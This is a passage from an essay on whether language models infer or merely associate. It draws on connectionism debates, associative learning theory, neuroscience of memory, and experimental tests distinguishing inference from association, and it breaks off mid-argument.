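2. A single gate unit, with a threshold of 20, fires only if every position matches.
3. Each of 20 output units has a threshold of 2. It fires if the gate is on and the unit at its position in the "then" part is on, so the output becomes a copy of the "then" part.

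This takes 81 units, apart from the rows that hold the premises. It performs modus ponens on any of about a million propositions, including ones the designer never considered. It is a general operation because it works the same way whatever its contents. Its parts are no more sophisticated than those of the plain association between snow and closed shops.

### "Mere" implementation

Critics of neural networks have long accepted that such arrangements are possible, but they deny that this shows networks can explain thought. In the 1980s, connectionists tried to explain the mind with networks of simple units, while classicists explained it with structured symbols and operations that respond to their structure. Rowlands (1994), in *Connectionism and the language of thought*, summarises Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma. If a network only associates unstructured representations, it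 is "mere associationism" and can't explain much of cognition. If it uses structured ones, it shows only how the brain might implement a classical system and adds nothing new to the explanation of thought.

A neural network that merely implements a classical architecture doesn't provide a new theory of the mind. But a machine that implements an inferring system still infers, so only the other half of the dilemma threatens the claim that language models reason. Fodor and Pylyshyn state that a neural network can implement a classical architecture, so two of the strongest critics of associationism agree with the reply's main conclusion.

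Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, held that networks can account for structured thought without implementing a classical system, and that symbols only approximately describe what networks do. He thought a network's representation of a concept varies with its context, so "coffee" is represented differently in a can with coffee, a tree with coffee and a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing throughout. If its meaning shifts even a little between the premises, they argue, the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion. It is also not enough for both relations to be transitive, since nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris.

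Their example shows that approximate symbols can't guarantee valid inference, but not that people have exact ones. Millière notes that people and language models both reason more accurately about familiar and plausible content, which would be surprising if either reasoned purely from logical form. A standard of inference that requires exact symbols might exclude much human reasoning.

Smolensky also designed a way to encode structured thoughts in a network, in which a concept is represented by different units depending on its role. Fodor and McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a process can respond to the parts of a thought only if those parts are explicitly present in its representation, as words are in a sentence, and that in Smolensky's scheme they are not. They added that human thought always has this structure and that a theory should explain why it must. They argued that showing a network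 can handle structure isn't enough, because a connectionist could just as easily wire up a network without it.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original case against networks can't be right because it rules out too much. They show that a network with one node for each concept can't combine concepts into structured thoughts, and then say that spreading each concept over many units makes no difference. Since every network represents concepts in one of these two ways, the argument would cover all networks, including those that implement classical computers. It would also seem to cover the brain. Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who proves that life can't arise on any planet and then exempts Earth because everyone knows it is inhabited.

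Chalmers thinks the mistake is to generalize from single nodes to patterns across many units. If each concept has a fixed node, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" activate the same nodes, so the network can't distinguish them. A pattern across many units can appear in different places. In the 81-unit network, for example, the code for "it is snowing" can appear in the row for facts or in the row for "if" parts. *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (Chater and Oaksford, 1990) had made the related criticism that connectionists had been trying to build structured representations all along.

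Chalmers also tested Fodor and McLaughlin's claim about explicit parts. One network learned to compress sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units, with no separate place for each word. Five possible words for each of three slots gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network, trained on 75 of the pairs, learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive version without unpacking it into words. It converted the other 50 correctly and did equally well in the opposite direction.

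This is good evidence that a network can respond to structure without first extracting the parts, and a system that had merely memorised 75 pairs would have failed on the rest. But the first network had already learned to encode all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. Chalmers grants that the training was unrealistic, because people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. The step is a valid inference, since "Michael is loved by John" follows from "John loves Michael", but it is a very simple one.

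Chalmers responds to the demand that a theory explain why thought must have structure by arguing that a brain with different wiring might lack that structure too. The important question is whether a system of the right kind would still develop it under other conditions. Answering that requires a theory of development, which neither side had.

The same dilemma has since come up with larger networks. Millière describes philosophers who hold that if deep networks match people on structured tasks, they must do so by implementing a "language of thought", a system of sentence-like symbols in the mind. Whether they do depends partly on how specific that claim is. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Lormand distinguishes implementing a version of the language of thought that someone had already proposed from implementing any language of thought at all, which a network could do without matching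 an existing proposal. Millière warns, however, that the claim would be trivial if a language of thought were defined loosely enough to fit every network with some structure.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, offer a compromise based on David Marr's levels of analysis. A theory at the computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, while one at the algorithmic level describes the process the system uses. They propose that, for both people and language models, logic and grammar describe the problem, and processes more like those of neural networks approximate the solution. If so, a model whose answers agree with logic may contain nothing that resembles a logical rule. They add that it is still unclear when researchers should conclude that one system implements another.

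### What associative learning can produce

So far, the clearest examples of networks that follow rules are ones that people designed. A critic could accept these examples and still doubt that associative learning would ever produce such a network. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) considers what the success of AI implies about associative learning.

Rothschild finds supervised learning at the centre of very different systems. In supervised learning, a training program corrects a network against known targets, such as the next token for a language model. An image generator learns to predict the noise its developers have added to a picture, and a chess program can learn to predict how promising a position is, using later positions and results to correct its predictions. None of these tasks looked like supervised learning at first, so researchers had to find a way to recast them.

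According to Rothschild, this supports the old associationist ideas that one basic mechanism can learn many different things and that it learns gradually by correcting errors. The correction rule closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning. Rothschild also thinks the success of deep learning has nearly destroyed a once-influential argument against associationism. As recently as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why such networks can't explain structured thinking.

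But Rothschild also credits the design of a network, which shapes what it can learn. Networks for vision, for example, are built to process every small area of an image in the same way, and transformers have attention. Classical associationists had nothing comparable. Some critics go further and argue that even error correction abandons associationism, whose appeal was its simplicity. How much credit association deserves therefore depends partly on how broadly one uses the word.

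Rothschild's most useful point for the debate about reasoning is the distinction between slow training and the fast processing of the trained model. Training may be largely associative, but what it produces "is not itself associationist". The same was true of the pupil who learned long division through drill. Rothschild also says that trained systems do something that "looks much more like reasoning than like conditioning", but this judgement is about their performance and doesn't come from examining particular steps inside them.

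### Does the reply prove too much?

The two arguments show that associative implementation is compatible with inference and that a step can be direct without being associative, but not that any given model infers. A brain uses neurons both to work out whether the shop will close and to associate salt with pepper, so the fact that brains are networks can't show which of these the Dallas circuit resembles.

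The reply removes one reason for saying that a system can't infer, but it doesn't show that the system does. Some critics will still find it too generous. Every physical process consists of parts that act on other parts, and if that never counts against inference, a river or a row of falling dominoes would seem to infer too. Taken literally, this objection misreads the reply, which doesn't imply that rivers or dominoes infer, just as the fact that living things are made of atoms doesn't imply that stones are alive.

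The worry behind the "mere association" objection is still fair. If a defender answers every criticism with "brains are like that too", nothing could refute the claim that language models reason. To avoid this, the defender has to say what distinguishes inference from other processes at a level above units and weights.

Part of the answer is that, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, states that represent goals help to cause what people do but not what a river does. They were replying to Smolensky, who had suggested that a river fails to be a cognitive system only because it can't satisfy a large range of goals under a large range of conditions. They objected that this depends on how one counts goals, since a river that "wants" to reach the sea could also be said to want to get halfway there first, and then halfway again.

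Requiring the steps to connect representations excludes rivers and dominoes, but not the association between salt and pepper. A test for inference must also consider what the steps depend on. The two networks for the snowy day have the same sort of parts, and both represent the snow and the closed shop. Calling one modus ponens and the other association is more than a choice of words, because the two descriptions make different predictions. If we switch off the conditional while it is still snowing, only the associative network will still predict that the shop will close.

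## Whether brains are associative devices

The argument from brains assumes that a brain is a network of cells that excite and inhibit one another, and that experience shapes the strength of their connections. Most neuroscientists would agree, but a minority led by the psychologist Randy Gallistel would not. The dispute involves three claims: that brain tissue is associative, that brain learning is associative, and that thinking consists of associative transitions. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two.

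### Synapses as the store of memory

Neurons meet at synapses, where an impulse in one cell releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection from one cell to another grows stronger when both are active together. A simple formula for this is:

Δw = η · x · y

Here Δw is the change in connection strength, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving cells, and η sets the speed of learning. Johansson (2015), in *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism*, gives the example of two neurons, A and B, that both excite a third, D. If A and B repeatedly fire at almost the same moment, their synapses onto D strengthen, and D later responds to them with more impulses. If their firing is weak or uncorrelated, the synapses weaken. Neuroscientists call the lasting increase long-term potentiation and the lasting decrease long-term depression.

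There is good evidence that these changes affect what animals remember. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, describes a 2014 experiment in which researchers created a fear memory, inactivated it and brought it back by using light to strengthen and weaken synapses in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. In another experiment, researchers erased the spines (small protrusions that hold most of these synapses) that had formed in the motor cortex while an animal learned a task, and the animal lost its memory of that task in particular. But Gershman argues that such experiments don't show where the brain stores a memory, because synapses may only be needed to express it.

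Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists. Of those who answered the question, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connectivity and synaptic strength rather than molecular details. This clear majority falls short of the "clear consensus" declared in a prominent 2016 review. Fewer than one in eight of those invited took part, so the figure is only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

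### Prediction error and blocking

Leon Kamin showed in the late 1960s that a stimulus can regularly come just before a shock without becoming a signal for it, contrary to what Hebb's formula predicts. He taught rats that a noise meant a shock, then presented the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear of it. Rats trained only with the noise and light together did fear the light, so the earlier training with the noise had blocked learning about the light.

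Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with a rule that Texas Wesleyan University's *Theoretical Accounts of Classical Conditioning* sets out term by term:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a stimulus and an outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. α measures how noticeable the stimulus is and β how intense the outcome is. λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV adds up the strengths of all the stimuli present. The difference λ − ΣV is the prediction error. It is large when the outcome comes as a surprise and zero when the animal fully expects it. With αβ = 0.3 and λ = 1, the first three pairings of noise and shock go as follows:

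| Trial | V before | Prediction error | ΔV | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

Each pairing of the noise with the shock closes 30% of the remaining gap between the noise's associative strength, V, and its maximum of 1, so after n pairings V = 1 − 0.7ⁿ. After 16 pairings, V is 0.997. If the light now joins the noise, the prediction error is only 0.003, and the light gains about 0.001. For rats without the earlier training, the light reaches 0.30 on the first trial, 0.42 on the second and 0.468 on the third, because it shares the available strength equally with the noise. These rats learn much more about the light, even though both groups experience it with the shock equally often.

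Kamin gave a similar explanation, that a shock the animal already expects has no effect on learning. Pearce and Hall (1980) contrast this approach with theories in which the signal, not the shock, loses its effectiveness.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a rule driven by prediction error is still associationism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* compares the simplest form of association to a footpath that gets firmer with each use. Blocking refutes that version, because the light is paired with the outcome equally often in both groups. According to *Kamin's Blocking Effect*, some researchers treat blocking as cognitive processing. The rule also requires the brain to add up several expectations and compare the total with what happened. This is hard to reconcile with the traditional view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of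 Philosophy states it, that associative learning mirrors patterns in the world without adding structure of its own. Rescorla nevertheless saw this research as a continuation of work on conditioning, while Gallistel and others use the same findings against associationism.

Part of this dispute is about whether "associationism" describes how learning happens or what it produces. Learning from prediction error is more sophisticated than counting pairings, but it still produces one number for the strength of a link. Critics of language models need the second, broader sense of the word, because these models also learn by correcting their predictions.

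### Gallistel and King's case for a readable memory

In their book *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), Gallistel and Adam King argue that strengths of this kind can't be the basis of memory. According to the review *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), they argue that many mental capacities require a memory that the brain can write to and read from, which the standard picture in neuroscience can't accommodate. They conclude that the brain probably keeps such a memory in molecules like RNA, and that neuroscientists should therefore adopt a theory of the mind as a digital computer.

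Their main example is dead reckoning, which means working out one's position from the distance and direction of each movement. A desert ant wanders about until it finds food and then heads straight back to its nest, even without landmarks. To do this, it has to update its position relative to the nest after every stretch of the journey:

- new east–west position = old position + distance × cos(direction)
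- new north–south position = old position + distance × sin(direction)

An ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 metres north is 50 metres from home in a straight line. It has never walked that line, so it can't have learned the route by repetition. It needs a running total of its movements that it can read, add to and store again.

Gallistel and King also think that memory must be addressable, so that the brain can find a particular item. Nautilus' *Here's why most neuroscientists are wrong about the brain* explains that a computer looks up two items by their addresses, combines them and stores the result at a new address. Scrub jays, which hide and recover thousands of caches of food, seem to need something similar. *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition* (Nagle, Stevensen and Ball, 2021) reports that they also avoid caches whose food they have since learned is perishable.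 To do this, a jay has to combine what it stored about a place with something it found out later.

It is hard to see how V could do this. A strength of 0.51 could come from two pairings with αβ = 0.3 or from a single pairing with αβ = 0.51, so nothing that reads V afterwards can recover how many pairings there were, how intense the shock was or how long it took to arrive. Yet animals do learn such intervals. Gershman describes a 1995 experiment in which an outcome came five seconds after the end of one cue. The animals then experienced that cue followed by a second one. They responded more strongly to the second cue, although it had never come before the outcome. This makes sense if they had learned when to expect the outcome and worked out that the second cue was closer to it. A chain of two associations should produce a weaker response to the second cue.

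However, Gallistel and King's claim is too strong if it covers every possible use of connection strengths. Nagle and colleagues consider a correlation matrix memory, a type of network Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. In a small version, two input units encode two food trays, tray A as (1, 0) and tray B as (0, 1). The units' connections to an output unit have weights of 0.3 and 0.45. The code for tray A produces an output of 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.45 = 0.3, and the code for tray B produces 0.45. Each code works as an address, which the network uses to read the number stored in a weight. Hebb's formula could store the first number in one step, with η = 1 and the output unit held at 0.3. Replacing that number would also require removing the old value. Codes that overlap would interfere with one another. So weighted connections can form an addressable memory, at least on a small scale. Whether synapses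 in real brains are precise and stable enough to work this way is an empirical question.

### Sudden learning in individual animals

If learning strengthens a link a little on every trial, an animal's response should grow gradually. Graphs of learning usually show this pattern, but most of them average over many animals. In 2004 Gallistel and two colleagues looked at animals one by one and found that most went from hardly responding to responding fully within a few trials, a jump that averaging had hidden. If four animals learn suddenly, on trials 10, 20, 30 and 40, their average climbs in steps of 25 percentage points, and with more animals it would look smooth. Balsam, Drew and Gallistel, in *Time and Associative Learning*, add that animals learn the interval between two events very quickly, before they begin to respond to the first.

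Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, write that belief in a gradual learning curve is still largely unchallenged among neuroscientists who study brain systems. But the monkeys in *Purkinje Cells in Crus I and II Encode the Visual Stimulus* typically went from mixed results to near-perfect performance in almost a single step.

Defenders of gradual learning can reasonably answer that a link may grow gradually before the animal starts to respond. Harris fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning when to approach a food tray. Many started late, but their response rate then rose fairly gradually. A link that grows as the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts, combined with a response threshold, fitted the data equally well. In the calculation above, a rat that responds only when V exceeds 0.5 would not respond after the first trial but would start after the second, although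 V rises smoothly throughout.

How suddenly someone learns also depends on the task. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, people learned either a task with a rule to discover or one in which they had to memorise each item. The average learning curves for the two tasks were nearly identical, but individuals learned the rule task suddenly, after many trials of guessing, and the memorisation task gradually. Sudden learning is therefore weak evidence about how the brain stores what it learns.

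### Intervals stored in single cells

The best evidence for Gallistel's side comes from eyeblink conditioning. If a tone regularly comes a fixed time before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. Purkinje cells, which are neurons in the cerebellum, fire constantly and inhibit the cells that produce the blink. The eye closes when a trained Purkinje cell pauses, so the cell must pause at the right moment.

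According to the standard explanation, the timing comes from the network. Different groups of input cells are active at different moments after the tone, and learning changes the synapses of those that are active just before the puff. Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* by bypassing the network. In ferrets without a working forebrain, they stimulated the fibres that lead directly to a Purkinje cell, using regular pulses that carried no information about elapsed time. After 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, they stimulated the fibre that normally signals the puff.

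After training, 23 cells paused at the correct time, 19 of which had also been recorded before training. The pauses were deepest within the last 75 milliseconds before the expected signal. Johansson reports that test stimuli lasting from 17.5 to 800 milliseconds all produced a pause with the learned timing. Blocking inhibition from neighbouring cells left the pauses largely intact. A uniform change in the strength of the stimulated synapses can't explain these results, so the cell itself seems to store the interval.

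Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, analysed 106 more cells from 54 ferrets trained with intervals between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds. Each pause was a single unusually long gap between impulses. Longer training intervals produced later and longer pauses, and the variation from trial to trial grew in proportion. Animals' timing behaviour shows the same pattern.

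In a separate set of ten cells, four showed signs of a pause by the second trial. Gallistel and colleagues infer that a single experience can write a duration into the cell. They argue that it must, because a brain with no readable record of the first interval couldn't tell that the second was the same. But the pauses in all ten cells kept developing over many trials, and some recordings began after the animal had experienced a few pairings. Gallistel and colleagues also assume that learning requires such a comparison. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't require one, since it improves the prediction on each trial without identifying the pairing as a repeat.

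These experiments are strong evidence that synaptic strengths don't store everything a brain learns, but weaker evidence for the memory that Gallistel and King describe, because they don't show other cells retrieving the stored interval and calculating with it. Johansson and Germund Hesslow have suggested that learning selects proteins whose reactions take about the right amount of time. In that case the cell would be tuned to an interval and might not contain anything like a written number.

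### How defenders of synaptic memory respond

Other evidence against synaptic storage concerns time and stability. Hebbian changes generally require two cells to fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other, yet animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours later. Spines in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, last only one or two weeks. Fruit flies remember smells they learned to avoid as larvae, although metamorphosis takes apart the relevant synapses. In a 2015 experiment, rodents learned to fear a place and were then given a drug that prevented synapses from strengthening. They seemed to have forgotten the fear, but it came back when researchers used light to activate the cells that had been active during learning.

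Defenders have answers to much of this. Chemical traces of an earlier event can extend the window for learning. Several synapses between the same two cells may preserve a memory together, and the brain may repair weakened synapses by replaying the memory. Gershman accepts that such mechanisms could cope with ordinary turnover, but finds cases like metamorphosis much harder to explain. Gallistel and King also objected that a synapse is too large to be the basic unit of memory, because each synapse involves two cells. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* treats this as an advantage, since an association has to connect the cells that represent one thing with those that represent another.

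More recently, *Persistently Increased Expression of PKMzeta and Unbiased Gene Expression Profiles* reported raised levels of the protein PKMζ for at least a month at synapses of cells that had been active when a memory formed. The paper notes that it did not test whether the memory depends on the protein. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson, 2026), a review of the debate, concludes that exclusive storage in synaptic strengths remains unproven, while the molecular alternative still lacks a well-tested mechanism. It also describes a third possibility, that the pattern of which cells connect to which holds the memory. This would explain why the frightened animals' memory survived the drug, and it would keep the memory in the network. Mace and colleagues think that different species, or different memories in one brain, may use different stores.

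Gershman proposes that molecules inside cells store a model of how hidden causes in the world produce what an animal senses, while synapses store what a network of neurons needs to infer the probable causes of those sensations. This is still a hypothesis, but it is interesting for the debate about reasoning because in it, molecules store the facts and the network does the inference.

### Whether human conditioning is reasoning

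Gallistel's criticism of the associative account of learning starts from what memory must contain. Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued against the account in 2009 on the grounds that people learn that one event predicts another by forming and evaluating propositions, such as "the tone means that a shock is coming", which takes effort and attention. On their view, a person in a blocking experiment may reason that the noise already brought the shock and adding the light changed nothing, so there are no grounds for blaming the light. That conclusion follows only if a second cause would have made some difference, such as making the shock stronger.

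Some evidence comes from implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure indirectly, for example by how quickly people sort words and pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which people read about a man who broke into a building and seemed to ransack it. They then learned that he had broken in to save people from a fire, and their implicit attitude to him changed at once from negative to positive. If the first attitude had been only a link between the man and something bad, one new fact shouldn't have reversed it. Other studies found that reading a single evaluative statement produced stronger implicit attitudes than repeated pairings did. These results show that propositions can change implicit attitudes, but they don't show that every kind of conditioning works through propositions.

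Pierre Perruchet had already found a case in 1985 that is difficult for the propositional view. People heard a tone that was followed by a puff of air to the eye on a random half of the trials. After a run of puffs, they expected another one less, as in the gambler's fallacy, but they blinked at the tone more often. If the blink depended on what they believed about the next trial, it should have become less frequent. Animals without a working forebrain can also learn to blink at a signal, as the ferrets did, so conscious reasoning is an unlikely explanation for this kind of learning. Human learning probably includes both associative and propositional processes.

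### Which claim the reply needs

The reply needs only the claim about tissue, because the argument from brains works however the connections formed. Whether brain learning is associative matters only if a defender also wants to say that language models acquired their abilities in the same way as people. The claim about thinking would undermine the reply, because if all human thought were associative transitions, people would never infer and the argument's first premise would be false.

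If Gallistel is right, the argument's description of the brain is incomplete, because some of what the brain learns is stored in molecules inside its cells. A defender could then no longer cite the brain as proof that a system can reason with everything it has learned stored in its connection strengths. The argument from Carroll's regress would be unaffected, since it isn't about brains. The 81-unit network that performs modus ponens would still show that threshold units can carry out a step of inference, but only on premises that something else supplies. The VAX would still show that simple switching elements can carry out inference, but it has the kind of memory that Gallistel and King say a brain must have.

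Their position therefore gives critics a more precise objection than "mere association". Critics could argue that reasoning requires a memory that a system can write to and read from as it works, and that a language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question. But the model can also use information stored outside its weights, since attention can retrieve activity from earlier in the text, and the words the model writes become part of its input. Asking the model about a city and a state it has just read about for the first time would also test how well this works as a memory.

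## Tests that tell an inferential step from an associative one

Critics and defenders need to agree on what makes a step from one thought to another an inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, offer an unusually exact definition. They treat inference as a mental process that psychologists can investigate, and leave aside whether it justifies its conclusion. They also name several features that distinguish it from association, some of which might work as tests for a language model.

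### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A step from state A to state B is one if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have separate meaningful parts, as sentences do.
2. The system's architecture contains a rule that leads from A to B because of how their parts fit together.
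3. No other factor is responsible for the step.

Rules of inference need thoughts that divide into parts the way sentences do. There is a right way to divide the sentence "Bananas are often yellow", and "nas a" isn't one of the resulting parts. A picture of a banana can be divided anywhere, because any piece of the picture still shows a piece of the banana. A rule of inference might lead from any thought of the form "X is an AN" to "X is an N", where A is an adjective and N is a noun, so that someone who thinks Bertha is a brown cow will then think she is a cow. The rule depends on the arrangement of the parts and on logical words like "if" and "not", but not on what else the thought is about.

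The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, since requiring that would start Carroll's regress. A rule belongs to the architecture if thoughts of one form lead to thoughts of another form unless something outside the process interferes, such as a shortage of memory or a blow to the head. The rule doesn't have to be innate, so a network could acquire one through training.

A network can meet the definition. The three-unit network for the snowy day fails the second condition because its unit for "if p then q" has no parts. The 81-unit network passes because it holds the "if" part and the "then" part of a conditional in separate rows and responds to a match whatever the codes stand for. Chalmers's network, which turned active sentences into passive ones, is harder to classify because it had no separate place for each word. Its steps weren't inferences if the parts have to be explicitly present,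 as Fodor and McLaughlin required, but they may have been if it is enough for the network to treat sentences according to their structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that human thoughts have such parts and defend the assumption by pointing to how much it explains. A critic who simply applied it to language models would be assuming the point in dispute.

Some steps are neither inferences nor associations. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system with a fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". If conditioning couldn't change the routine, it wouldn't be an association. It wouldn't be an inference either, because the rule is about rain and not about logical form. So evidence that a step in a model isn't associative doesn't show that it is inferential.

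The definition also requires a linking premise for steps that depend on meaning. A person who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" infers it only if they also use the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise the two thoughts are just associated. By this standard, the Dallas experiment doesn't settle whether the model inferred "Austin". It showed that "Texas" and "say a capital" combine to produce "Austin", but not that the model held two structured premises, one about Dallas and one about Texas. The same doubt applies to a person who answers the question at once.

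### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, argues that inference requires more than a rule. He describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he isn't inferring the second from it. Boghossian concludes that in an inference the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the taking condition. It would also explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem straight from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that without the proof.

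This condition seems to rule out a lot of human thinking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe someone too absorbed in a book to consciously notice the apartment door opening. The landlord is usually the one who opens it, but the landlord is abroad this week, and a moment later the reader believes their roommate is home. A simple association would have brought the landlord to mind, so the reader probably inferred that it was the roommate, without any conscious view about what supported what.

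McHugh and Way (2016) add three difficulties in *Against the Taking Condition*. Young children seem to reason, though they may lack the concept of one thing supporting another. If taking is a belief, it presumably must be rational, and the obvious way to reach it is by another inference, which would need its own taking. It is unclear how the taking could help produce the conclusion without becoming an extra premise, as it does in Carroll's story.

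Boghossian answers in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) that a thinker can tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion. People who have learned to unlock a phone keep following the steps long after they stop thinking about them. He suggests that children understand the word "so" early on. He also answers the threat of a regress by saying that people grasp the most basic support relations by intuition, without inferring them.

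The reply lets quick human inference count as inference, but it weakens the case against machines. If a taking can be tacit, the evidence for it has to come from how someone thinks and behaves, and a model could in principle provide such evidence. Boghossian instead excludes machines because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. He says openly that he chose the notion of inference that matters for judging whether people are rational. That choice is reasonable for that purpose, but whether anyone would blame a model for a bad conclusion isn't evidence of how the model reached it.

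Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that a rule built into the architecture already fills most of the role that Boghossian gives to taking the premises to support the conclusion. They reserve a richer kind of inference for people who would also endorse the step, meaning they are disposed to think "this, therefore that". A logician who rejects modus ponens might still make the step automatically but wouldn't endorse it. Chatbots often write "therefore", but that doesn't show that anything like an endorsement guided the step.

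### Logical form and the masked premise

According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, associations are insensitive to logical form. The thought "that is not a brown cow" activates whatever a person associates with "brown" and with "cow", despite the "not". An inference from that thought should depend on the "not".

Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*, tested whether people draw logical conclusions automatically. Fifty-four students read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" for 2.5 seconds and had to remember it. Then a number appeared for 50 milliseconds, masked by a row of random characters shown for 83 milliseconds before it and another after it. Finally a target number appeared, and the students pressed a button to show whether it was odd or even. Afterwards, nobody reported having noticed the masked number.

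This task doesn't require any reasoning. But anyone who had completed the modus ponens after a masked 3 would already have 8 in mind, and should respond faster when the target was 8. The researchers compared these trials with ones that had the same sentence and target but an irrelevant masked number, such as 5. They excluded 13 students who remembered the sentences poorly, which left 41.

| Visible sentence | Masked number | Target | Response compared with an irrelevant masked number |
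|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a 3 then there is an 8 (modus ponens) | 3 | 8 | 21 ms faster |
| If there is a 3 then there is an 8 (affirming the consequent) | 8 | 3 | 10 ms faster, not reliable |
| If there is a 3 then there is not an 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 ms slower, not reliable |
| There is a 3 or there is an 8 | 3 | 8 | 16 ms slower, not reliable |
| If there is not a 3 then there is not an 8 (modus tollens) | 8 | 3 | 6 ms slower, not reliable |

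Affirming the consequent is a fallacy because there could be an 8 without a 3. A symmetric association between the two numbers should have helped the students as much with this fallacy as with modus ponens. An association formed regardless of the words "not" and "or" should have helped in the third and fourth cases, where the numbers came in the same order. The numbers also changed at random from trial to trial, so the students can't have relied on links they had learned before the experiment.

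The evidence is less neat than this suggests. The 10-millisecond effect for the fallacy is about half the effect for modus ponens, and Reverberi and colleagues compared modus ponens with the average of the control problems, not with the fallacy alone. The masking was also imperfect. In a second experiment, people who knew that something would appear between the masks correctly judged whether it was a letter or a number 56% of the time. A third experiment therefore focused on the 18 of 43 participants who did no better than chance at identifying the masked number. They were 14 milliseconds faster for modus ponens and 4 milliseconds faster for the fallacy, but the effect for the fallacy wasn't reliable. Selecting people by one low score probably let in a few who sometimes saw the number but guessed badly on that test. A similar finding, that people can add numbers without awareness, has since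 failed to replicate.

Telling inference from association depends more on whether the effect followed the logic than on whether people saw the number. In a fourth experiment, modus ponens again sped up responses (by 17 milliseconds), but the fallacy didn't. Sentences like "There is a 3 before the 8" had no reliable effect, which suggests that not every one-way relation between the numbers is enough to speed up responses.

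The experiments support at most one automatic rule, modus ponens. Reverberi and colleagues also tested modus tollens and the disjunctive syllogism (there is an A or a B, there is no A, so there is a B), which are equally valid, but neither had an effect. Nor did "Every 3 is together with an 8" followed by a 3. If logic in general were part of the architecture of the mind, we would expect more of these inferences to have an effect.

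Researchers could adapt this design to a language model by putting the conditional and the second premise in the prompt and measuring how much they raise the probability of "8" compared with an irrelevant number. Masking kept the students from reasoning deliberately, and asking the model to answer at once, without written steps, would be the equivalent. If "8" also became more likely after "if there is a 3 then there is not an 8", the model would be responding to the numbers rather than the logic.

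### Evidence, extinction and the prompt

Another way to tell an inferential step from an associative one is by what can change it. Someone who learned that bananas are really red, and that an elaborate prank had fooled them, would stop inferring that a banana is yellow. Evidence doesn't change associations like the one between salt and pepper.

Psychologists recognise two ways of weakening an associative link. In extinction, one of the pair keeps appearing without the other. Counterconditioning weakens a link between a thing and a good or bad feeling by pairing the thing with the opposite feeling. It isn't certain that either method removes the link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that extinction may leave the old link in place and add a new one, perhaps tied to a particular context, and that fears sometimes return after they seem to have gone. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum,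 in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, accept that extinction measures association but isn't what association consists in.

This test is nearly useless for a model's weights. Ordinarily only further training changes them, and training resembles conditioning, so every stored link in every model would count as associative. Even weights that carry out a general rule would count, since enough contrary training would damage those too.

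Suppose a user asks a chatbot to imagine that Texas moved its capital to Houston last year, and then asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A current chatbot will normally answer "Houston". One sentence in the prompt has overridden a link that training built up over many examples, and no weights have changed. Extinction, by contrast, takes repeated exposure.

A critic can reply that this is association working faster. "Capital" and "Houston" have just appeared together, attention can fetch recent words, and the recent pairing beats the old one. When the conversation ends, the model goes back to "Austin", much as a fear returns after extinction in one particular room. The single override fits both explanations. Other sentences in the same place would separate them:

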